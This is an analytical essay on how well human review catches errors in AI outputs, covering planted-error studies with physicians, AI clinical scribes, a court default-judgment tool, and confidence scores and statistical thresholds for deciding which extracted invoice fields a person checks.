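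Infosys' figures are also hard to reconcile. Almost 40% of the executives who had experienced damage called it severe or extremely severe, which Infosys defines as threatening the company's existence. An average loss of $400,000 a year hardly fits that definition. The executives may have been thinking of reputational damage, which the survey didn't price, or they may have chosen too strong a word.

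Infosys compares these losses, which equal about 8% of companies' AI spending, with the 25% that companies spend on responsible-AI controls, and calls the difference a high premium. But companies lost that 8% with the controls in place, so the comparison would support cutting the controls only if losses would have been similar without them. If losses would otherwise have been 40% of AI spending, the controls saved 32%, which is more than they cost. If losses would have been 10%, the controls saved only 2%. The survey can't show what companies would have lost without the controls.

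### Why the loss side is harder to measure

A company can time its clerks, and most review software records when a person opened and closed an item, but an error that nobody notices leaves no such record. Rudge found the invented sources in the welfare report because it attributed to a colleague a book he knew she hadn't written. If the AI had invented a book by someone he had never heard of, he might not have noticed. In Western Australia, critics first raised the fake references on Reddit, and Guardian Australia reported the wrong totals only later, after the report had attracted attention.

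Checking more closely for errors therefore makes losses appear to grow. In the Infosys survey, companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI reported 16% higher losses than companies with smaller teams. Infosys suggests that larger teams make more AI projects possible and also detect more incidents. A company with very low recorded losses may have good software or may not be checking for errors.

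Many errors that are noticed stay between the two parties. Deloitte said it had resolved the matter of the welfare report directly with the client. The Finance Department learned of the errors from the press. The refund became public only because the client was a government answerable to a parliament, and a private client would usually have no reason to disclose one. Even public clients may disclose little. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a health-care report for a Canadian province that attributed fake studies to real researchers. *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that a watchdog said it could not investigate, and that Deloitte had helped draft the government's response to journalists' questions.

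Private settlements hide most errors, so public cases understate how often errors happen. The public cases also tend to involve large fees and well-known firms, so they probably overstate what a typical error costs. Their average would therefore be a poor estimate of the review rule's *L*, the loss from an error.

Other losses appear long after the error. A wrong tax code may not be discovered until an audit three years later, and a missing contract clause may go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute. Suppose a company makes errors at a steady rate during the first year of a new system, and discovers each one at a random time within four years of making it. By the end of the first year, it will have discovered only about an eighth of them. If it bases its review policy on that year's losses, it will review too little, and by the time it discovers the remaining errors, it may have replaced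 the software that made them.

Large error counts are easy to overinterpret because the loss is so uncertain. In *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems*, Landy points out that an agent making 10,000 decisions a day with a 1% error rate creates 100 problems a day. Landy is the chief technology officer of Billtrust, which sells software for collecting customer payments, and the piece comes from an eBook published with the company. He offers no data for the 1%, so his figures are only an illustration, and he doesn't say what a problem costs.

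Lijo's break-even calculation can be applied to this example. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions at three minutes each would take 500 hours a day. If the reviewers caught 70 of the 100 errors and introduced none, they would spend about seven hours for each error they prevented. Full review would make sense if a typical error led to a week of arguing with a customer, but not if it took ten minutes to correct. Landy recommends that people monitor exceptions and approve only high-stakes actions. A company that doesn't know its average loss can ask the staff who dealt with 20 past errors how long each one took, then check whether the average is close to seven hours.

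## How many errors reviewers catch

The value of a review step depends heavily on the share of errors the reviewer catches, which is 70% in most of the earlier examples. Approval logs don't record missed errors, so some researchers plant errors in AI drafts and count how many the reviewers correct.

### Planted errors in messages to patients

Joshua Biro and colleagues published one of these experiments in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 practising primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis,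 a life-threatening complication, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% (seven to nine physicians) sent the faulty drafts without any edits, so at least four others edited the message but left the error in. A clinic therefore can't assume that an edited draft was carefully reviewed.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected published catch rates in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They put the rate in this experiment at about a quarter to a third, for both factual errors and omissions. The experiment used only four errors, so a different choice of errors could have given quite a different rate. The small number of physicians adds further uncertainty. Five of the 20 noticed what was missing from the ketoacidosis reply, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 11% to 47%.

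The catch rate in a real clinic could be higher or lower. The physicians knew that no patient would receive these messages, which may have made them less careful. On the other hand, 22% of the drafts contained an error, and physicians who come across errors less often may not look as closely.

Reviewers did better in some other studies. Fox and colleagues cite one in which clinicians had the source document next to the AI's text and found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could notice from the report alone. They found 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. The narrative review *For the record* reports that human review of notes produced by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of 88%. Those errors may be easier to catch because speech recognition often produces obviously odd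 text and a clinician may remember what was said. Errors were also common in those notes, so reviewers had good reason to look for them.

These differences are too large for one catch rate to suit every workflow. The physicians' rate is probably too low an estimate for clerks who compare invoice fields with an image of the page, but it may be about right for staff who approve drafted emails without opening the file.

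### Errors in AI-written clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician reviews and signs. Two 2026 studies estimated how many of these drafts contain errors. The errors were the scribes' own rather than planted, so the researchers first had to decide what counted as an error.

The larger error count comes from Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*. They work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output, but they did not test their own product. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 then searched the notes, proposed 13,678 errors and judged 5,898 of them important. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared these with the transcripts and rejected any they reasonably could, and a third model settled disagreements.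 The models upheld 618 findings, which amount to roughly 265 distinct errors because several searches often found the same one.

By this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. Many of the errors involved allergies or medication. Two of the three scribes also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where no examination was possible.

Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing what the models had decided. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 she saw. But they also judged every rejected candidate in their samples to be a real failure, nine in the first sample and four in the second. The models had rated these candidates important, so they don't represent all the rejected ones. However, they suggest that the models' strict standard excluded some real errors.

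The measured error rate depends heavily on the standard applied. When the researchers gave the models a more lenient instruction and changed nothing else, the share of candidates that the models upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Across standards, between 28% and 97% of the notes in that sample contained an error. A fair comparison of two scribes therefore requires the same reviewers and the same instructions for both.

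The second study is a preprint by Henry Bergman and colleagues, all of whom work for the company whose scribe they evaluated. Fox and colleagues report that it covers 385 consultations in five countries. Unassisted clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

Dividing 6.2 by 24.4 gives a catch rate of 25%, very close to the result of Biro's experiment. But this calculation is valid only if every note the automated reviewer flagged had an error and it flagged every note the clinicians identified. The preprint presents the two figures only as bounds. If half of the flagged notes had no errors, the clinicians would have found about half of the faulty ones.

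It is hard to tell which flags are right. In a separate preprint by Bergman and others, ten outside clinicians judged whether an automated reviewer's flags were genuine. Their agreement with one another was 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less carefully for evidence against it. It may explain some of the missed errors in Biro's experiment, where 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. But physicians can also miss errors for other reasons, such as not knowing the current vaccination guidance. To show automation bias, a study must compare reviewers who use the AI with similar reviewers who do the same task without it.

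Reviewers also have less reason to look closely when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. In June 2026, Crosman reported in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders and industry observers were starting to worry about "automation complacency", in which bored workers overlook the mistakes of AI models that are usually right.

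A clerk who confirms 200 invoices a day encounters ten errors a day if the software is wrong 5% of the time, but only one a week if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. After several days without finding an error, she may start to press "confirm" more quickly. Laziness may not be the reason, since the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment also skipped most of its checks when he told it that errors were rare.

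If reviewers become less careful as software improves, the number of errors they miss will fall by a smaller percentage than the number the software makes. Suppose an update cuts the software's errors from 20 to 5 per 1,000 invoices, but the clerk's catch rate drops from 60% to 30%. The software then makes 75% fewer errors, but the clerk misses only 56% fewer, down from 8 to 3.5 per 1,000 invoices. The clerk now catches 1.5 errors per 1,000 invoices instead of 12, so at $2 a review, the cost of catching one error rises from $167 to $1,333.

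In this example, a company that still assumed a 60% catch rate would keep reviewing for too long, because the error rate above which review saves more than it costs, *c*/(*dL*), doubles when the catch rate *d* halves.

### Why omissions are hard to find

A reviewer can check a false statement against a record, but an omission leaves no statement to check. If an email to a hinge supplier doesn't mention that four cartons are missing, every sentence in it can still be correct.

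Links from each statement to its source help much less with omissions than with false statements. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) points out that a doctor can follow a link to verify a claim about a patient, but has to read the whole record to find everything the AI left out. Doing so would cancel the time saving that justified using the AI.

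Omissions also seem to be common. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 sentences in AI-written notes, which found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47% (hallucinations are statements the source doesn't support). According to Fox and colleagues, the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, while the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes. A transcript is usually longer than its note, so the gap in the number of errors was probably even larger than the gap between the rates. In other audits by human reviewers, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors.

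The evidence that people miss omissions more often than false statements is weaker. The physicians in Biro's experiment caught both at about the same rate, possibly because they reviewed the drafts without the source document, as Fox and colleagues note. They had to rely on their own knowledge to find either kind of error and couldn't check false statements against the source, which usually makes them easier to catch. The experiment also had too few planted errors to detect a moderate difference.

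AI reviewers are clearly better at detecting additions and alterations than omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an AI judge on pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a planted error. The judges ranked the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a second model as a checker may therefore do little to catch omissions, even if it finds false statements well.

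The judges did better when they weren't asked an open question about whether anything was missing. In one version, the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best of the original scoring judges. The new version also had more room to reason, which accounts for part of the gain.

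This approach still misses most omissions, and its results were very different on notes from real products. The same prompt flagged 85.1% of the product notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of those in which the earlier study had found no error. Some of those flags may have been right, since that study used a strict standard. A clinic would still have to adjust the threshold on its own notes before using such a tool.

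Reviewers can also work from a checklist. A clerk who has to confirm the quantity received, the amount in dispute and the requested remedy is more likely to notice if one is missing than a clerk who only decides whether the email looks right.

### Showing reviewers the source passage

Some of the best evidence that software can improve human review comes from a study of court filings requesting default judgments, which are rulings for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. The main trial court in Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year in debt cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

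Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a tool that uses GPT-4.1 to check requests for default judgment against legal requirements. For each requirement, the tool recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes supporting passages from the filings. It first discards any quotation that it can't find in the filings.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the tool. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of twelve cases. Three research assistants had independently assessed every case, and the researchers used the majority view as the correct answer. The errors were defects in real filings, not planted ones.

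Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, at about 94% compared with 88%, so they made nearly 50% fewer mistakes. They were also 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. The largest improvements came on requirements where students had to search many pages for a particular fact.

Much of the gain came from fewer mistaken rejections. On one requirement, the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, 70% of the unaided students' rejections were mistaken, compared with 43% for students with the tool. The tool's effect on finding real defects is less certain. Across all requirements, the unaided students found about 67 of 89 defects and the aided students about 75. Worledge and colleagues caution that there were too few defects for firm conclusions about individual requirements.

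The experiment also gives direct evidence of automation bias. Students who used the tool caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students judged correctly. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, and the benefit from following correct recommendations outweighed the harm.

Averaged across the seven requirements, students using the tool were right about 93.7% of the time and the tool alone about 92.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the students corrected at least half of the tool's errors but improved its accuracy by only one point, they must also have overruled roughly 3% or more of its correct recommendations. If they had corrected and overruled at the same rates with a tool that was wrong less than about 5% of the time, their review would have added more errors than it removed.

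It is also unclear how much the citations contributed, because no group received the recommendations without them. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students that suggests citations help. Highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

Time and a checklist may matter as much as the tool. The researchers examined 92 requests for default judgment and found six with defects serious enough to rule out a default judgment, but the court had granted all 92. In the experiment, even the unaided students rejected 73% of cases with such defects. Unlike the court's attorneys, they worked through an explicit list of requirements and had up to ten minutes per case.

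### Flags, planted errors and deciding first

Software can also point reviewers to possible omissions. Bedi, Lin and colleagues tested this in *CARE* (2026), where three clinicians compared AI summaries with the original medical documents and marked important sentences that the summaries had left out. For a random subset of the documents, the software flagged possible omissions and hallucinations. All three clinicians marked more true omissions with the flags.

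The flags covered 56.7% of the true omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3%, for a total of 79%. That total includes every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician agreed with the flag. The 50.4% that Fox and colleagues cite comes from the same study and appears to be the rate without flags. Only 17.7% of the flags were true omissions according to the researchers' reference labels, so a clinician would have to read five or six flags to find one. The clinicians' own marks were no more precise, which suggests that they and the researchers often disagreed about what was important enough to include. Clinicians with the flags also left 44% of the hallucinated sentences unchanged.

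Reviewers could also decide before they see the AI's answer, so that it can't influence their first judgement. The main drawback is the time this takes. In the court experiment, students took about 49 seconds per requirement without the tool and about 37 with it. Reviewers who decided first would need at least as long as the students without the tool, plus time to compare the two answers. This might be worthwhile for a few high-stakes decisions, but for most documents it would use up much of the time the AI saves.

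An organisation can also plant known errors in its normal review queue, as long as it removes any that reviewers miss before the documents go out. If reviewers catch 33 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 25% and 43%. Reviewers might be more alert when planted errors give them more to find, and the measured rate would then be higher than their usual rate without planted errors.

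Planting a realistic omission takes some care. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and only 71 passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

Biro, Pines and colleagues write in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (2026) that few vendors provide systematic evidence of how clinicians detect errors in their products. Buyers may therefore have to run their own tests, and the researchers recommend local ones such as simulations. Two of the five work for Suki, which sells an AI scribe.

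### How many errors escape after review

The share of errors that go uncorrected depends on how many outputs people review and how many of the errors in them they catch. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, and people review a random 69%, the rate in Dynatrace's survey. Reviewers see about 138 of the errors. If they catch a third of those, as the physicians did at best, they correct 46. The other 154, or 77%, go uncorrected.

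This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real organisation, because the two inputs come from different settings. The 69% comes from a survey of executives and may not be a share of decisions. The catch rate comes from 20 physicians who reviewed messages to fictional patients.

In the example, if people reviewed every decision and still caught a third of the errors, 67% would escape. If they reviewed 69% of decisions but caught two-thirds of the errors in them, 54% would escape. Doubling the catch rate would catch more than twice as many additional errors as reviewing the remaining 31% of decisions.

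The 77% figure also depends on the reviewed decisions being a random selection. If the 69% of decisions that people review contain 95% of the errors, and reviewers catch one-third of the errors they review, 68% of all errors remain uncorrected.

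## How systems choose which items a person sees

Sending reviewers the items most likely to be wrong catches more errors than sending them a random selection of the same size. Most document systems try to do this with a confidence score, which the software attaches to each value it extracts, such as an invoice total. Values that score below a threshold go to a person, and the rest continue through the workflow without review.

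Coverage is the share of items that the system accepts without human review. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted items. Suppose the software extracts 10,000 fields and gets 500 of them wrong. Moving the threshold could then have these effects:

| Threshold | Fields accepted | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Fields sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 500 | 100% | 5% | 0 |
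| 0.80 | 9,000 | 180 | 90% | 2% | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 8,000 | 80 | 80% | 1% | 2,000 |
| 0.95 | 6,000 | 30 | 60% | 0.5% | 4,000 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 6 | 30% | 0.2% | 7,000 |

Selective risk is an average, so it can be low even when the least certain accepted fields are often wrong. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 saves 1,000 reviews and raises selective risk only from 1% to 2%, but the 1,000 fields that are no longer reviewed contain 100 errors, a rate of 10%. A company that applies the review rule should compare the cost of a review with that 10%, because the decision affects only those fields.

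Raising the confidence threshold never increases coverage, but Lonkar points out that it doesn't always reduce selective risk. If the software gives its highest confidence scores to fields from a supplier whose layout it misreads, a higher threshold sends correct fields from other suppliers to review while still accepting the wrong ones.

The score also needs to be calibrated if a company wants to read it as a probability, meaning that outputs scored at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A company that chooses its threshold by counting errors on its own documents does not need calibration, as long as correct fields tend to score higher than wrong ones.

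### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to get a score is to ask the model for one. Researchers often judge such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct field scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), from the Singapore bank OCBC, tested two models on invoices and order forms. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.74. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) measured an AUROC of 0.69 for an older model, GPT-4o, on real invoices.

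Some models score higher. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) measured 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 5 on shop receipts, but only 0.61 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Stated confidence can therefore be useful, but a company can't assume it will remain so after switching to a cheaper model.

The scores are weak partly because the model can't detect many causes of its errors. Kumar points out that a model can copy a badly scanned character with high confidence because the text it received looked normal. A model can also read every character correctly and choose the wrong value. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite gave the document's print time as its issue date, with 94% confidence. In another, it confused the sender and the customer, with 95% confidence.

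Confidence scores based on a model's internal probabilities can also be far too high. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open-weight models on tasks that included data extraction and question answering. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. The models were most overconfident on the tasks where they made the most errors.

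Asking the same model several times and checking whether its answers agree helps only a little. Jin and colleagues queried each document five times and got an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.73, no better overall than stated confidence from one query. Kumar found that five queries raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.74. Repetition exposes errors that vary by chance. If a model mistakes the delivery address for the billing address because of the page layout, it will probably do so every time, and the agreement will wrongly suggest that the answer is right.

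Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these repeated errors using trivia and science questions. They counted an error as repeated if the model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 extra attempts. A detection method that measures how much the answers vary had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors, but 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so this weakness may matter more as models improve.

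A second model can help select items for review because it often makes different mistakes from the first. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Two models reading the same faint scan may agree on a wrong digit more often than that.

### OCBC's checks on the page and the value

Jin and colleagues replaced the model's own confidence with a score built from 34 measurements of each extracted field. They sort these into three groups:

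- Perception covers whether the value is legible. The software measures the sharpness, contrast and height of the print, counts easily confused characters such as 0 and O, and compares the model's reading with that of a separate OCR program. The model's stated confidence is also in this group.
- Layout covers whether the value is where that field usually appears. The software locates the value on the page, measures its distance from the nearest label, and compares its position with that of the same field on up to 50 past documents with a similar layout.
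- Validation covers the content. The software checks date and currency formats, the check digits in bank account numbers, and whether net plus tax equals the total. It also records whether a second model extracted the same value.

A statistical model made of many small decision trees learns from labelled examples how to combine the measurements into one probability. When the two AI models disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher probability instead of automatically sending the field to a person.

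| Documents | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, all checks | Coverage at ≤10% error, stated confidence | Coverage at ≤10% error, all checks | Coverage at ≤5% error, stated confidence | Coverage at ≤5% error, all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.70–0.74 | 0.92 | 0.1–1.6% | 49.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 28.1% |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.60–0.61 | 0.997 | 0.1–7.0% | 72.3% | 0.1–1.4% | 68.4% |
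| Advertising order forms | 0.55–0.60 | 0.93 | 0.1–2.9% | 70.8% | 0.1–1.5% | 41.3% |

Jin and colleagues report an improvement in AUROC from 0.54–0.74, for the models' own signals, to 0.90–0.99. At a target error of at most 10%, coverage rose from 0.1–7.0% to 49–72%. The results for real invoices are the most relevant to an accounts department. For those invoices, halving the permitted error rate cut coverage from 49% to 28%. Coverage hardly fell for the synthetic invoices, probably because they were clean and came from a limited set of templates.

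The models extracted only 52% to 64% of the fields correctly in the first place. Names and identifiers had to match the reference exactly apart from accents, capitals and punctuation, which may account for some of the errors. Such a low starting point limits coverage however good the score is. Kotte gives the limit as a formula. If a share *μ* of all outputs is wrong and at most a share *α* of the accepted ones may be wrong, the system must send at least

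(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

of its outputs to review. This minimum applies when every output it sends to review is wrong, which would require a perfect score. On the real invoices, one model, Qwen3.6-27B, got 48.3% of fields wrong, so its coverage at a 10% target could not exceed 57%. With OCBC's three groups of checks, but without the step that chooses between two models' values, it reached 39%. At a 5% target the limit was 54% and it reached 21%. Better scoring could therefore still add a good deal of coverage, especially at the stricter target, but going beyond these limits would require a model that reads more accurately.

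The coverage figures don't apply to a company whose software reads 98% of fields correctly, because it would meet a 10% error target without any review. Such a company would presumably want a much stricter target.

The number of similar layouts the system had seen before influenced the score most. An invoice from a new supplier therefore tends to score lower and go to a person, which is sensible. But the checks mostly test whether the software read the page correctly, and a forged page can be readable. If a criminal copies a regular supplier's invoice and replaces the bank account with another valid one, the new number will be legible, in the usual place and confirmed by both models.

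Kumar's system supports the general approach. It combines 40 measurements, some of them from a second reading in which the same model lists whatever it finds on the page instead of filling in a form. Its AUROC on real invoices was 0.93, and 99.1% of the fields in its highest confidence band were correct. The test set had only 267 fields, though, so that band probably contained just one or two errors.

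### Setting a threshold that carries a guarantee

To choose a threshold, a company can take documents that the scoring model was not trained on, have people establish the correct values, and count the errors at each possible threshold. Choosing the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate meets the target is often too optimistic, because the company is picking from many thresholds one that happened to do well on this sample.

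Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested models that choose from a list of options, such as which department should handle a message. With the obvious method, accuracy fell below the promised level in 147 of 190 evaluations. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, set thresholds on 200 simulated items with a 5% error target, and the true error rate exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials.

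OCBC uses the procedure in *Learn then Test* (2021), which tests each threshold statistically. A threshold passes only if the sample contains so few errors that a system with a true error rate above the target would rarely produce so few. A company can start with the strictest threshold, move down step by step until one fails, and use the last one that passed.

Suppose the target is 10% and a threshold accepts 200 fields in the sample. The number of errors it may contain depends on the promise the company wants to make:

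| Method | Most errors allowed in 200 fields | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate | 20 | Nothing about new documents |
| Add one error and one field before dividing | 19 | At most 10% on average, over many repetitions of the whole procedure |
| Learn then Test at 90% confidence | 14 | At most 10%, with a 90% chance that the sample was not misleadingly good |

If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of finding 14 or fewer errors would be about 9%. The chance of finding 15 or fewer would be 14%, which is too high for a 90% guarantee. The company can therefore promise an error rate of no more than 10% only if the rate it observes is 7% or lower.

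Learn then Test's guarantee held in all 190 of Brom and Weigang's evaluations. It held in four of six cases when they collected new items from elsewhere, because it assumes that new items resemble those in the sample. Learn then Test also lowers coverage. In Zhou and Wang's simulations, the exact version of the test accepted fewer than 1% of items at the 5% target, because 200 labelled items were too few to justify accepting more.

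The guarantee covers accepted items as a whole, not each invoice or supplier. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a tutorial on related methods, notes that an overall guarantee can hold even if all the errors fall in one group. Its remedy is a separate threshold for each group. For invoices, that would require enough labelled examples from every large supplier or document type.

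### Why the simple method fails on documents

Gurram tested these methods in August 2026 on 800 shop receipts, from which Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted 13,859 fields. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among accepted fields. For each method, Gurram randomly split the receipts in half 40 times, set the threshold on one half and measured the errors on the other. The simple method, which adds one error before dividing, failed in three ways, most of which Gurram measured on an earlier set of 6,901 fields.

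Errors cluster within documents. One creased receipt can cause errors in ten fields, so 1,000 fields from 100 receipts provide less evidence than 1,000 fields from 1,000 receipts. Gurram estimates that clustering cut the effective sample size roughly in half. Even with a score fitted on separate receipts, the error rate averaged 10.5% and exceeded the target in half of the 40 trials.

Fitting the score and setting the threshold on the same data is a much larger problem. A flexible scoring model picks up accidental patterns in its training examples and looks more accurate on them than it is on new documents, so the company sets the threshold too low. In Gurram's test, this produced coverage of 41.6%, but the error rate was 12.7% and 95% of the trials exceeded the target. Using separate receipts for the two steps reduced coverage to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%.

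Tied scores can leave no usable threshold, because a threshold must accept either all fields with the same score or none of them. Gurram discovered this by accident when a software fault set one of the score's five signals to zero for every field, which cut the number of distinct scores from 1,702 to 257. The strictest available threshold accepted 245 fields, of which 11.4% were wrong, so the system could not guarantee a 10% error rate for any of them. A model's stated confidence is prone to the same problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 13 different values across thousands of fields.

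After correcting for these problems, Gurram reports results for several strengths of guarantee:

| Guarantee | Coverage | Error rate among accepted fields | Trials above 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate at most 10% on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 19 of 40 |
| 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 1 of 40 |
| 90% confidence, adjusted for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0 of 40 |
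| 90% confidence, if documents are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0 of 40 |

The practical method produced the 31.8%, and a company that used it would have had nearly an even chance of exceeding its target. The guarantee in the last row is the only one whose assumptions fit documents, but under it the system could not accept any fields in 19 of the 40 trials. It also limits a slightly different quantity, the error rate averaged across documents, so a receipt with two accepted fields counts as much as one with twenty. The first row uses a better scoring model than the others, so stricter guarantees explain only part of the fall in coverage.

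This test was hard because only 49% of the extracted fields were correct. On a set of scanned forms where 67.6% were correct, the practical method accepted 49.1% of fields with an error rate of 9.3%. Better extraction would probably raise coverage further, but errors would still cluster because a bad scan spoils several fields at once.

OCBC's guarantee is also calculated over fields, and Jin and colleagues describe no adjustment for clustering. The error rates they measured among accepted fields stayed within the targets, but a bank that relied on the stated confidence level would have less evidence than the number of fields suggests.

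The true error rate in Gurram's test may have been well below the measured 9.7%. Three people independently judged 149 of the accepted fields and found two errors, or 1.3%, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 4.8%. Gurram attributes the difference to the automatic marking, which had wrongly counted some correct fields as errors. But people overturned 21% of the errors it had flagged, which would lower the measured rate only to about 7.7%. Either the marking was much harsher on accepted fields than on the rest, or something else explains the gap.

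### Why a 10% target is too high for payments

If a company received 1,000 invoices a month, with 12 fields each, and accepted half the fields at a 10% error rate, it would enter 600 wrong values in its accounts every month.

Leaving accepted fields unchecked saves money only if errors cost little. If checking an invoice costs $2, checking one of its 12 fields costs about 17 cents. With a reviewer who catches 70% of errors and introduces none, and an error rate of about 10%, checking every accepted field would save money if the average error cost more than about $2.40. At a 5% error rate, the threshold is about $4.80. A wrong product description may cost less than that, but a wrong amount or bank account will usually cost far more.

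If an error costs $500, the same calculation justifies accepting a field without review only when its chance of error is below about 0.05%, or one in 2,100. To show at 90% confidence that accepted fields meet this limit on average, the company would need about 4,800 independent fields with no errors, and perhaps twice as many if errors cluster as they did on the receipts. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Gurram reports coverage for targets close to this strict. Their results show that better scores can greatly increase coverage at a given error rate, but not that half of a company's payment fields can safely go unreviewed.

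A reliability target for individual fields is less strict than it sounds when applied to whole documents. If a document has ten fields and each is 99% reliable, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99^10, or about 90%. At 90% reliability per field, it is about 35%. To get 99% of documents entirely right, each field would have to be about 99.9% reliable. These figures assume that errors are independent. Because errors cluster in a few bad scans, the share of documents with no errors is somewhat higher than these figures suggest.

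*RealDocBench* (Joshi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores document-reading software both by the share of values it gets right and by the share of questions for which every requested value is right. A company that wants straight-through processing needs the second, stricter score, at least for the fields that determine the payment.

Coverage also shrinks when it is measured by document instead of by field. Even at OCBC's best result of 72% of fields accepted, only about 4% of ten-field documents would have every field accepted, if each field's acceptance were independent of the others.

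### Fixed rules and random audits

Fixed rules select items without estimating how likely each item is to be wrong. Companies commonly report sending a person every payment above a set amount, such as $5,000, every credit note, or every action they can't undo. These rules need no labelled documents, and staff can predict which items they will select. But a rule based on amount sends a clerk thousands of large invoices that the software read correctly, and lets through a small invoice that the software could barely read. Someone who knows the limit can also split a large invoice into several small ones to avoid review.

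Rules and confidence scores work best together because a payment's amount and reversibility help estimate what an error would cost, and the score helps estimate how likely an error is. Lonkar recommends judging how critical a value is by its use as well as its field name. A wrong date in a search index is a nuisance, but the same date can be legally critical if it sets a filing deadline.

Some items should go to a person whatever their score. Lonkar lists failed arithmetic checks, unrecognised currencies, unsupported document types and critical values with no visible source on the page. If the software times out, it should also hold the item for review.

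A company can't tell from fixed rules or scores how many errors it is accepting. Clerks correct low-scoring fields, so the company learns about errors there, but nobody checks the high-scoring ones. If the software misreads a new layout with high confidence, those errors won't appear in the review queue. The company can detect them only by having people check a random sample of accepted items against the source.

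A threshold also becomes less reliable as documents change, even if the company set it with a statistical guarantee. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. In 14 of the 16 cases where the model's overall error rate on the new data was above the target, the error rate among accepted outputs was too. Brom and Weigang set a threshold for 95% accuracy on English requests, and it achieved that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants.

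In simulations by Zhou and Wang, thresholds with a guarantee failed in at most 1% of trials when the new items came from the same groups as the labelled ones, and in 9% to 30% when they came from other groups. In another test, using software that detects faulty machines by sound, nearly all the failures came from one type of machine, valves. Similarly, nearly all the failures in an invoice system could come from one unusual supplier.

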